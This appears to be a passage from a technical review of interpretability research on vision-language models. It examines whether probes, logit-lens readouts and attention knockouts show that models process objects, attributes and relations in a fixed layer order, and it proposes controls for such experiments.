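In all six models, verbs have the lowest success rate and are the last to become readable. Colours come slightly before objects in two models but much later in Gemma 4 12B, which has no vision encoder. Objects and colours are hard to compare, though, because the objects come from COCO photographs and the colours from computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The attributes in the Visual Genome photographs mix colours such as "green" with properties such as "tall".

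Verbs that never became readable are counted as 100% in the average depth of 68.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so the average does not mean that verbs become readable around layer 25. Half of the verbs could have become readable at a depth of 36% and the other half never, and the average would still be about 68%. Verbs also seem to be less stable than objects. If every verb had stayed readable after its first success, the average share of successful layers would be about 31.8%, but it was 18.9%. Verbs were therefore readable in about 59% of the layers from their first success onward, compared with about 89% for objects.

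More seriously, the lens may produce the verb itself. When applied at an early layer, it runs the vector through most of the language model, whose feed-forward networks store many associations between words. A token that encodes only "horse" could therefore be decoded as "ride". Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared their method with other lenses but not with a baseline that had only the object names. A simple check would be to apply the lens to photographs of a man standing next to a horse and count how often "ride" still appears.

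The instruction may also have influenced the result, because it came before the image and the visual tokens could draw on it. In the verb test, it asked for a description of the objects' "actions and interactions". The researchers edited visual tokens to see whether the model's answers changed, but only for colours and shapes. Verbs may have scored low partly because a verb has to rank above nearly all the nouns that fit the picture. Each test used 50 samples, which is enough to show that verbs are harder to read than objects but not to locate verbs precisely.

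### A bag-of-words control

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, developed a control that relation probes on images usually lack. They applied it to CLIP's text encoder, mostly for spatial relations. They generated captions from Visual Genome's annotations, usually five short sentences long, and changed one colour or relation in each caption. For example, "A cup is on a table" became "A cup is beneath a table".

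They trained a linear probe on the original captions to identify the relation in question, then tested whether it identified the new relation after the edit. Their score at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{EICS}_\ell = \Pr\left[f_\ell(h_\ell(\tilde{x})) = \tilde{y}\right] - \frac{1}{|C|}$$

where $f_\ell$ is the probe, $h_\ell(\tilde{x})$ is the vector of the edited caption, $\tilde{y}$ is the new relation and $|C|$ is the number of possible answers. A score of 0 means guessing. The maximum is 0.938 for the 16 relations and 0.917 for the 12 colours.

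The bag-of-words baseline uses the same kind of probe but replaces CLIP's vector with a count of each word in the caption, which contains no information about word order or context. The baseline is still a demanding standard because the edited word is in the caption and an encoder could simply preserve it.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, last layer | 0.312 | 0.070 |
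| Average of all tokens, last layer | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Tokens of the edited word or phrase, last layer | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |

CLIP compares the image with a vector derived from the summary token, which comes at the end of the caption. This token keeps 94% of what word counts provide for colour, but only 19% for spatial relations. Some of this loss comes from compressing five sentences into one vector. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the token retained 98% for colour and 52% for relations.

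The near-perfect scores at the edited word's own tokens show that CLIP encodes which word is there, not that it represents a relation between two things. To test whether it represents relations, the researchers swapped the objects, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", which leaves the word counts unchanged. A probe on the summary token told original from swapped captions only 57.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

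At the summary token, the score for relations peaks at only 0.097, about a quarter of the baseline score from word counts. This peak is at layer 4, eight layers before the peak for colour, which is barely readable until after layer 10 and then rises sharply. Without the baseline, the layer profiles would misleadingly suggest that relations become readable before colours.

The edits also show when a probe predicts the relation from the objects. Since the nouns stay the same, a probe that infers "on" from "cup" and "table" will still predict "on" after the relation has changed. Both probes did this to some extent, predicting the old relation more often than chance by 8 percentage points with CLIP's vectors and 12 with word counts. A test on unedited captions would have counted these predictions as correct.

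A similar control for images would give a baseline only the names of the two objects. The useful quantity at each layer would then be

$$G_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell - \text{Acc}_{\text{names}}$$

If a probe for actions reaches 60% accuracy at layer 10, and guessing the action from the objects' names alone also reaches 60%, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the layer encodes actions. The test photographs should also include familiar pairs in less typical relations, such as people washing horses, so that guesses based on names fail.

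The study suggests another reason why CLIP's image encoder matched fruit scenes to phrases with directions so poorly. The summary vectors of the original and edited captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 when the edit changed a relation, compared with 0.943 when it changed a colour. Training against such similar vectors puts little pressure on the image encoder to distinguish "on" from "beneath".

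Garg and Shani tested actions only in a side experiment, with a probe that sorted relations into spatial, part-whole and action. After they replaced a spatial relation with an action, the probe classified 8.7% of the captions as actions, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Even in text, where the verb is written out, CLIP's summary vector barely reflected the change.

### Connections in diagrams

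Diagrams largely avoid the problem of object names, because the labels A and B don't reveal whether an arrow joins them. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on synthetic diagrams with five labelled nodes. The model was right 81.2% of the time about whether two nodes were connected, but only 53.9% of the time about which way the arrow pointed, where guessing gives 50%.

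The researchers trained linear probes on single patches at every layer of the vision encoder. The colour and shape of a node became easier to read with depth, while connections and arrow directions stayed near chance throughout. One reason may be that a single patch rarely contains information about both nodes. In the language model, probe accuracy changed little across the visual tokens, but for most properties it rose sharply at the question tokens that named the nodes. As with spatial relations, information about a pair is easiest to read after the question has specified it.

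Probes could also read the arrow's direction from the model's vectors better than chance, even though the model answered almost at random. Yoshida and colleagues tested which vectors mattered by taking those from which a probe could read a property and replacing them with an average vector. They compared the effect with that of replacing random vectors. At the input of the language model, replacing the vectors the probe could read lowered accuracy on a node's shape by 52 points more than replacing random ones, but lowered accuracy on connections by only 2.5 points more. The model may get information about connections from many patches at once, which probes on single patches would miss.

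In flowcharts, by contrast, probes on single patches could decode connections and arrow directions from the vision encoder. But flowcharts follow conventions, such as arrows usually running downwards, so a box's position may predict its connections, much as "horse" predicts "riding".

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2025), a student project at ETH Zurich by Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, found the opposite mismatch in the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. The model was shown simple shapes, some joined by arrows, and asked multiple-choice questions. It answered 92.1% of the questions about an arrow's direction correctly, but probes for direction were close to chance at every layer. On questions about which objects were connected, the probes did well but the model was right only 51.2% of the time. The two kinds of question differ in difficulty, since the direction questions named both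 shapes and the connection questions required the model to find them.

The probes probably failed to read direction because Geetha and colleagues gave them attention maps averaged over all 32 heads, not the vectors in the residual stream. Attention maps show how strongly one position draws on another, but not what information passes between them. If one head attends from an arrow's tail to its tip and another from tip to tail, the average can look the same whichever way the arrow points. Cao and colleagues had also found that attention weights reveal less than vectors. A probe given only the weights from UNITER's 144 heads identified the right relation 24.67% of the time, less often than one given only the detector's features.

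## Whether the order of the layers is the order of the processing

The mismatches in the arrow experiments suggest that a probe's success at a given layer is a poor guide to what the model does there. Yet layer profiles are the main evidence for all three views: that objects come first, that attributes come first, and that there is no common order.

### Readable, written and used

A layer writes a property when its output adds that property to a token's vector. The property is readable wherever a chosen tool can decode it. The model uses the property where it affects the answer, for example where attention copies it to another token that the answer depends on.

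Suppose a model with 30 layers and no separate vision encoder has to answer "What colour is the cup?" The colour might take this route:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccc}
\text{picture} & \xrightarrow{\text{layer 3}} & \text{cup's visual token} & \xrightarrow{\text{layer 22}} & \text{last token} & \rightarrow & \text{answer} \\
& & \downarrow & & & & \\
& & \text{probe} & & & &
\end{array}$$

Every arrow is a causal link, and none leads from the probe back to the answer. So if the link at layer 22 failed, the model would answer wrongly but the probe would stay just as accurate. Veikherman and colleagues found many such errors, where the right attribute was readable but the answer was wrong.

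A property can also become readable long after a layer has written it, because the logit lens can't detect a colour until the direction encoding it matches that of the output word. A property can even be readable before the model has computed it, as when a probe computes "left of" from two positions that the model has not yet compared.

The order in which a model uses information about objects and attributes depends on the question. To answer "What colour is the cup?", it has to find the cup before it can retrieve a colour, but to answer "What is the red thing?", it has to find the red region first. The visual tokens can be identical in both cases. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, the last token carries an object's location in earlier layers than its colour, although the visual tokens contain information about both from the start.

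For the question about the cup's colour, the imaginary model could have these layer numbers:

| | Colour | Object name |
|---|---|---|
| A layer writes it | 3 | 6 |
| The logit lens can first read it | 20 | 15 |
| The model uses it | 22 | 18 |

This model writes an object's colour before its name but uses the name first. A study using the logit lens would report that objects come before attributes, while a study of how the vectors form would report the opposite order.

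A later layer may only strengthen or rotate what is already in the vector, so it is hard to measure directly where a model adds information. One approach is to delete a layer's output and see what is missing afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this at the question tokens of LLaVA-1.5-13B by setting the output of either attention or the feed-forward networks to zero. They then checked how many of the top words predicted from the final vectors stayed the same. Deleting the feed-forward output from the first layer on reduced the overlap by about 90%, and deleting it at the last layer reduced it by about 25%. For attention, the figures were 60% and 10%.

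The feed-forward networks therefore seem to contribute more to the content of these vectors than attention does. The comparison between early and late layers is less informative. Each deletion covered nine consecutive layers where possible, but only one layer was left to delete at the top of the network. Deleting early layers also affects every layer after them.

Another approach is to train a model whose visual tokens skip the layers in question, as Fan and colleagues did with the early layers of the language model. Skipping the first five to seven layers even improved accuracy noticeably on tests of visual detail. The normal model may still add information to its visual tokens in those layers, but a retrained model can obtain any such information elsewhere. A property that a probe reads from a visual token at layer 5 probably came from the vision encoder.

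### A pipeline in a text model

Researchers had a similar dispute about text models. Traditional language software labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then parses the grammar, then works out who did what to whom and which words refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT, a text encoder from Google, had learned the same sequence.

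They used eight labelling tasks. For each task and each layer $\ell$, they trained a classifier that received a weighted mixture of all the layers up to $\ell$. If $S(\ell)$ is its score, the gain from adding layer $\ell$ and the expected layer of the task are

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1), \qquad \bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

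For example, suppose the scores at layers 0 to 4 are 60, 80, 85, 85 and 90. The gains are 20, 5, 0 and 5, so the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 0 + 20)/30, or about 1.7. The calculation leaves out the 60 points scored at layer 0, before BERT has done any processing. For word classes this excludes most of the task, because 89% of the labels were already correct at layer 0.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, word classes had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). A second measure, the weight a classifier learned to give each layer when it had access to all of them, produced the same general order. But the two measures put many tasks at different depths, with most of the gain in layers 1 to 7 and the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that most of the gain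 comes early because simple cues are enough for the easy examples.

The order held on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Here a supposedly later step corrected an earlier one. Tenney and colleagues also warn that finding a pattern with a classifier doesn't show how the model uses it.

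Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements but disputed the interpretation. They pointed out that the tasks differ in context length, the number of words a classifier must consider. A name is usually a few words long, while two words that refer to the same person (coreference) can be far apart. For coreference and three other tasks, the expected layer rose as longer examples were included. A task could therefore appear in a later layer because its examples were long, regardless of the kind of knowledge it required.

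The distribution of lengths could even reverse the order of two tasks. Within every range of lengths, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies spanning nine or more words with names spanning three to five, dependencies appeared to come later. By choosing different lengths for different tasks, they could produce 196 rankings of seven tasks. That is a small fraction of the 5,040 possible rankings, so some differences between tasks remained, but it is far too many to support a single pipeline. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) similarly found no conclusive evidence that BERT separates its knowledge by layer in this way.

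Later evidence supports part of the original claim. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They compared sentences that shared a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and sentences that paraphrased each other. Their similarity score is 0 for unrelated sets of vectors and 1 if the nearest neighbours coincide. For shared grammar, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when word order was preserved. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high from the middle layers until almost the last.

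Meaning becomes easier to read in later layers than grammar in this experiment, but grammar remains readable alongside it, so the model doesn't finish one before starting the other. The test sentences also favour finding grammar first. Sentences with the same grammar had the same classes of word in the same order, which is close to what the input provides directly, while paraphrases often had different words in a different order.

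Studies of images face the same difficulty, because a single patch can reveal a colour, but "left of" may involve two objects at opposite edges of the picture. If relations become readable in later layers than colours, the distance between the objects could be the reason. A fair comparison would include shapes that fit within a few patches and relations between small objects that touch.

### What happens when attention to the image is blocked

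The attention knockouts by Zhang and colleagues provide causal evidence about when models use an image. Their main model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, has 40 layers. They collected six types of question from GQA, averaging 920 questions per type, and used only those the model answered correctly. Each knockout covered a window of nine layers, and they recorded the relative change in the probability of the right answer, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ the probability after.

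| Connection blocked | Centre of the window | Type of question | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to question | layers 0–4 | all six | about 60% on average |
| Image to question | around layer 10 | choosing an attribute, a category or a relation; saying where an object is | about 21% on average |
| Image to question | around layer 10 | comparing two objects' attributes; logical questions | smaller |
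| Question to last position | middle layers | choosing an attribute | up to about 30% |

An attribute question was, for example, whether a door was made of wood or metal, and a relation question was whether the door was to the left or right of the bed. The size of the effect differed between question types, but it occurred in much the same layers. If the model retrieved an object's category first, then its attributes and then its relations, the falls should have occurred at different depths. Instead, the part of the picture that mattered changed with depth. In the early layers, blocking the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the fall, while around layer 10, blocking the objects' own patches did.

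The knockouts can't rule out a small difference in order. A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, so it would barely separate attributes retrieved at layer 9 from relations retrieved at layer 11. Zhang and colleagues also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on questions about choosing an attribute. The two falls occurred in the same order each time, but they began to merge when the windows were wide.

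The early fall is also harder to interpret than the later one. The patches outside an object usually far outnumber those inside it, so blocking them removes much more of the input. The attention weights must still add up to one, so question tokens that can't attend to the image attend more to text. This shift could produce vectors that later layers can't process well, even if the blocked patches held no information needed for the answer. The early fall was considerably smaller in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

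After the model has combined the image with the question, the answer forms quickly. The logit lens at the last position showed the probability of the lowercase answer rising from almost zero to between 20 and 70% around the middle layers. After about layer 20, the capitalized form of the same word replaced it, so the late layers were adjusting the form of an answer whose content was already settled.

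Some of this timing comes from the language model and doesn't depend on visual input. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original language model detailed captions instead of the image, information again moved from the question to the last position mainly in the middle layers. An attribute may therefore reach the last token at layer 20 because that is where this language model answers questions.

### When a model stops needing the picture

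Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, studied a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers. They asked it to describe 80 photographs and blocked attention to the image in various ways. Another language model compared each new description with the original and calculated an F1 score, which falls when the new description omits objects or adds new ones. Even descriptions that match well score only about 0.8, because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

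Blocking the image from layer 40 onward made almost no difference. When the image was available only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network, scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. Attention from the words for an object to its location was also most precise in those layers. It peaked on the object or within one token of it 72.8% of the time in layers 30 to 40, compared with 9.7% in the first ten layers.

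This seems to conflict with the large early effect in LLaVA. The models and tasks differ, but the different measures may also explain much of the discrepancy. If the probability of "wood" falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, "wood" may still be the most probable answer, in which case a score based on which objects the model names would not change.

Kaduri and colleagues also found that the words of the request store a rough summary of the image. When the words being generated could not attend to the image at any layer, they could still get information from the tokens of "describe the image", and the resulting descriptions had an F1 score of 0.4. They included the main objects but lost or changed details. For example, one description called an officer's white cap black. This suggests that the summary can hold an object without its colour, although the F1 score ignores attributes and so does not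 measure how often this happened.

In the opposite test, the generated words could attend to the image but the request's tokens could not. The score fell to zero, and the output was often an apology for not being able to see an image. The model still had access to the image, so missing visual information can't fully explain the failure. Perhaps the request's tokens normally signal that there is an image to describe. A knockout that disrupts a step like this can make it look as if the blocked connection carried the content of the answer.

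Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, tried to order visual abilities by the layers at which the model uses the image for them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they replaced the visual tokens at a single layer with those from another image while the model generated its answer. Recognising an object depended most on layers 0 to 10. The effect of the replacement peaked at layer 12 for counting, layer 18 for locating an object and layer 22 for reading printed words.

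These four tests differ in sensitivity. For recognition, the replacement image was blank, and a change to "no" counted as an effect. For counting and reading, any change in the answer counted. For locating an object, the model had to output a box that overlapped the object's new position by more than half. The blank image removes everything at once, which could be why the recognition test showed an effect at nearly every layer.

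A second experiment used standard tests and removed all visual tokens from a chosen layer onward. The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, TextVQA and CVBench, which Shi and colleagues use to test spatial reasoning:

| Layers with visual tokens | POPE | CVBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 32 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| first 24 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| first 16 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
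| first 12 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| first 8 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 |

When the model had visual tokens in only its first 12 layers, its score fell by about 3 points on the presence of objects but by 13 on spatial reasoning. This is some of the better evidence that objects come before relations, because it concerns what the model needs in order to answer, but it only applies to the order in which the model uses the information. The visual tokens may have contained the layout from the first layer, and the model may need them for longer on spatial questions because it has to find two objects and compare them. The experiment didn't test colour or shape separately, so it doesn't show where attributes would fall in the order.

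### Changing the wording and the form of the answer

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used probes to separate the content of an answer from its form. They showed a model photographs of dogs and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the image showed an animal. At every layer, they trained a probe to identify the breed from the last token, then tested the same probe after changing the question.

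One change affected only the wording, for example by using "picture" instead of "image". Another replaced "animal" with "plane", so the right answer became "no". The third kept the question but asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no. If a change in the question alters the last token's vector at some layer, the probe should become less accurate there.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the changes had little effect in layers 1 to 4. In the middle layers, even a new verb mattered, lowering accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. In deeper layers, accuracy recovered after changes of wording but stayed low when the answer had changed to "no". With 1 or 0 as the answer, it rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell again. Yu and Lee interpret this as four stages:

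| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | Qwen2-VL-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the image | 1–4 | 1 |
| Combining it with the wording | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Reaching the answer | 12–15 | about 10–20 |
| Putting the answer into words | 16 onward | 21–28 |

A third model, LLaVA-NeXT, had nearly the same profile as LLaVA-1.5. It divides images into about four times as many tokens, was trained on more varied instructions, and uses Llama 3, whose architecture resembles that of LLaVA-1.5's language model. Yu and Lee conclude that the architecture of the base language model determines how many layers each stage takes. The similar profiles of the two LLaVA models are good evidence that dividing the image more finely doesn't by itself shift the stages to different layers. The evidence that architecture shifts them is weaker, because Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA in its tokeniser, position encoding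 and training text.

The probe's accuracy can fall even if the model still has information about the breed, because the probe learned from one version of the question and the vector may have moved in some unrelated direction. Training a new probe on the changed question would show whether the breed was still readable. The study also made no interventions, so the names of the stages are interpretations of where the vectors change.

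The model didn't need the breed, since the correct answer was "yes" for both a poodle and a beagle. The probes could still read the breed from the last token, where the model prepares its answer. This shows that information can reach that position without affecting the answer.

### When the question changes the visual tokens

In most of these experiments, the question came after the image, so it could not affect the visual tokens. Song and colleagues tested what changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B when the question comes first. Their images contained a few coloured shapes, each covering a 4 × 4 block of visual tokens.

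In one experiment, the question singled out an object, for instance by asking what was above the green square. The researchers used a linear probe to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question had singled it out. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers. The researchers repeated the test with no question, with a caption that described every object, and with a caption about objects not in the picture. Accuracy stayed at chance throughout in all three cases, so the question had added information to the visual tokens about which object was relevant.

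This mark influences the answer. The researchers averaged the difference between an object's vectors when it was relevant and when it was not, then added this average to a different object's vectors. In a picture with one green shape, adding it to a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes. This worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same length did worse. A mark taken from one kind of question mostly worked for the others, and also on photographs.

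In later layers, the question also strengthened the attribute it asked about. To measure this, Song and colleagues built a vector for each colour and shape from pictures without any question. For an attribute $a$ and a prompt $p$, they then computed how strongly an object's 16 visual tokens matched that vector:

$$\text{Proj}_\ell(a,p) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} h_i^{\ell}(p)\cdot v_{i}^{\ell}(a)$$

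A prompt about colour strengthens the colour of a red square if it gives a higher value for "red" on that square than a neutral description does. Prompts about shape or colour mainly strengthened the attribute they mentioned. Singling out an object could also strengthen attributes that the prompt did not mention. For example, when the model had to describe whichever of two overlapping shapes was in front, both the colour and the shape of that object became stronger.

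Colours or shapes absent from the picture changed much less, which is a useful control. But the measure isn't corrected for vector length, so if the vectors grow longer with depth, as they often do in transformers, the same relative change will look larger in later layers.

A late peak for an attribute may be due to the question asked, even if the model encoded the attribute much earlier. Song and colleagues compared the effects of asking about shape and asking about colour, using pictures of one object each. When the question was about shape, Qwen2.5-VL's representations of objects with the same shape became more alike, relative to those of other objects, at layers 16, 19 and 22. The corresponding effect for colour was weaker and appeared by layers 25 and 28. These results show how the model adjusts attributes it has already encoded, so they are not evidence that it recognises shape before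 colour.

To test whether the late changes matter, the researchers froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onward. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right colour and for the other object's colour. Freezing from any layer, even one of the last, reduced this gap, so the model became less confident in the right answer. However, freezing blocks every change to those tokens, so the gap could have shrunk for some reason other than the loss of the strengthened colour. In a more specific test, the researchers added a colour's vector directly to the tokens. Adding it to the relevant object's tokens changed the model's confidence more than adding it to the other object's, especially in late layers.

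### What a layer profile needs to support an order

Researchers who want to know whether a VLM identifies objects before it relates them could show it pictures of two objects and train probes for each object's name and colour, and for the direction from one object to the other.

The probes should have equally difficult tasks. Using eight names, eight colours and eight directions would give each probe the same 12.5% chance of guessing correctly, but the tasks could still differ in difficulty, because similar colours are harder to distinguish than very different ones. The researchers could adjust the options until all three probes reached about the same peak accuracy. They should also vary the objects' size and the distance between them, and plot a separate profile for each range, as Slobodkin and colleagues recommend for context length. If direction becomes readable in a later layer than the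 name only when the objects are far apart, distance is the likelier cause of the delay.

Each probe also needs a control for what it could learn without the property being tested. For relations, this could be a baseline that uses only the object names, and for colours it could be grey or recoloured pictures. If the question comes before the image, researchers also need the kinds of neutral prompt that Song and colleagues used.

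Researchers should fix the onset threshold before they look at the profiles. In UNITER, the onsets of the same two profiles were between one and eight layers apart, depending on the threshold. An order is more convincing if it holds across several reasonable thresholds and in a repeat test with new pictures.

The profiles must also come from the same component and the same tokens. Comparing a colour profile from a visual token with a relation profile from the last token would confuse how the model encodes the picture with how it assembles an answer.

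Even a profile that meets all these conditions shows only when properties become readable. An intervention is needed to show that one depends on the other. If the name is ready at layer 8 and the direction at layer 15, either of these diagrams could be right:

$$\text{picture} \rightarrow \text{name} \rightarrow \text{direction} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{name} \leftarrow \text{picture} \rightarrow \text{direction}$$

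To distinguish them, the researchers could remove the information about the objects' names at layer 8, leave their colours and positions intact, and see whether the direction still becomes readable at layer 15. They would also have to check the model's answers to a question such as "Is the red thing left of the blue thing?" A question about a cup and a plate would not work, because the model would need the names to know which objects to compare. If the model can still answer the first question, it does not need to identify objects before relating them, even though their names became readable seven layers earlier.
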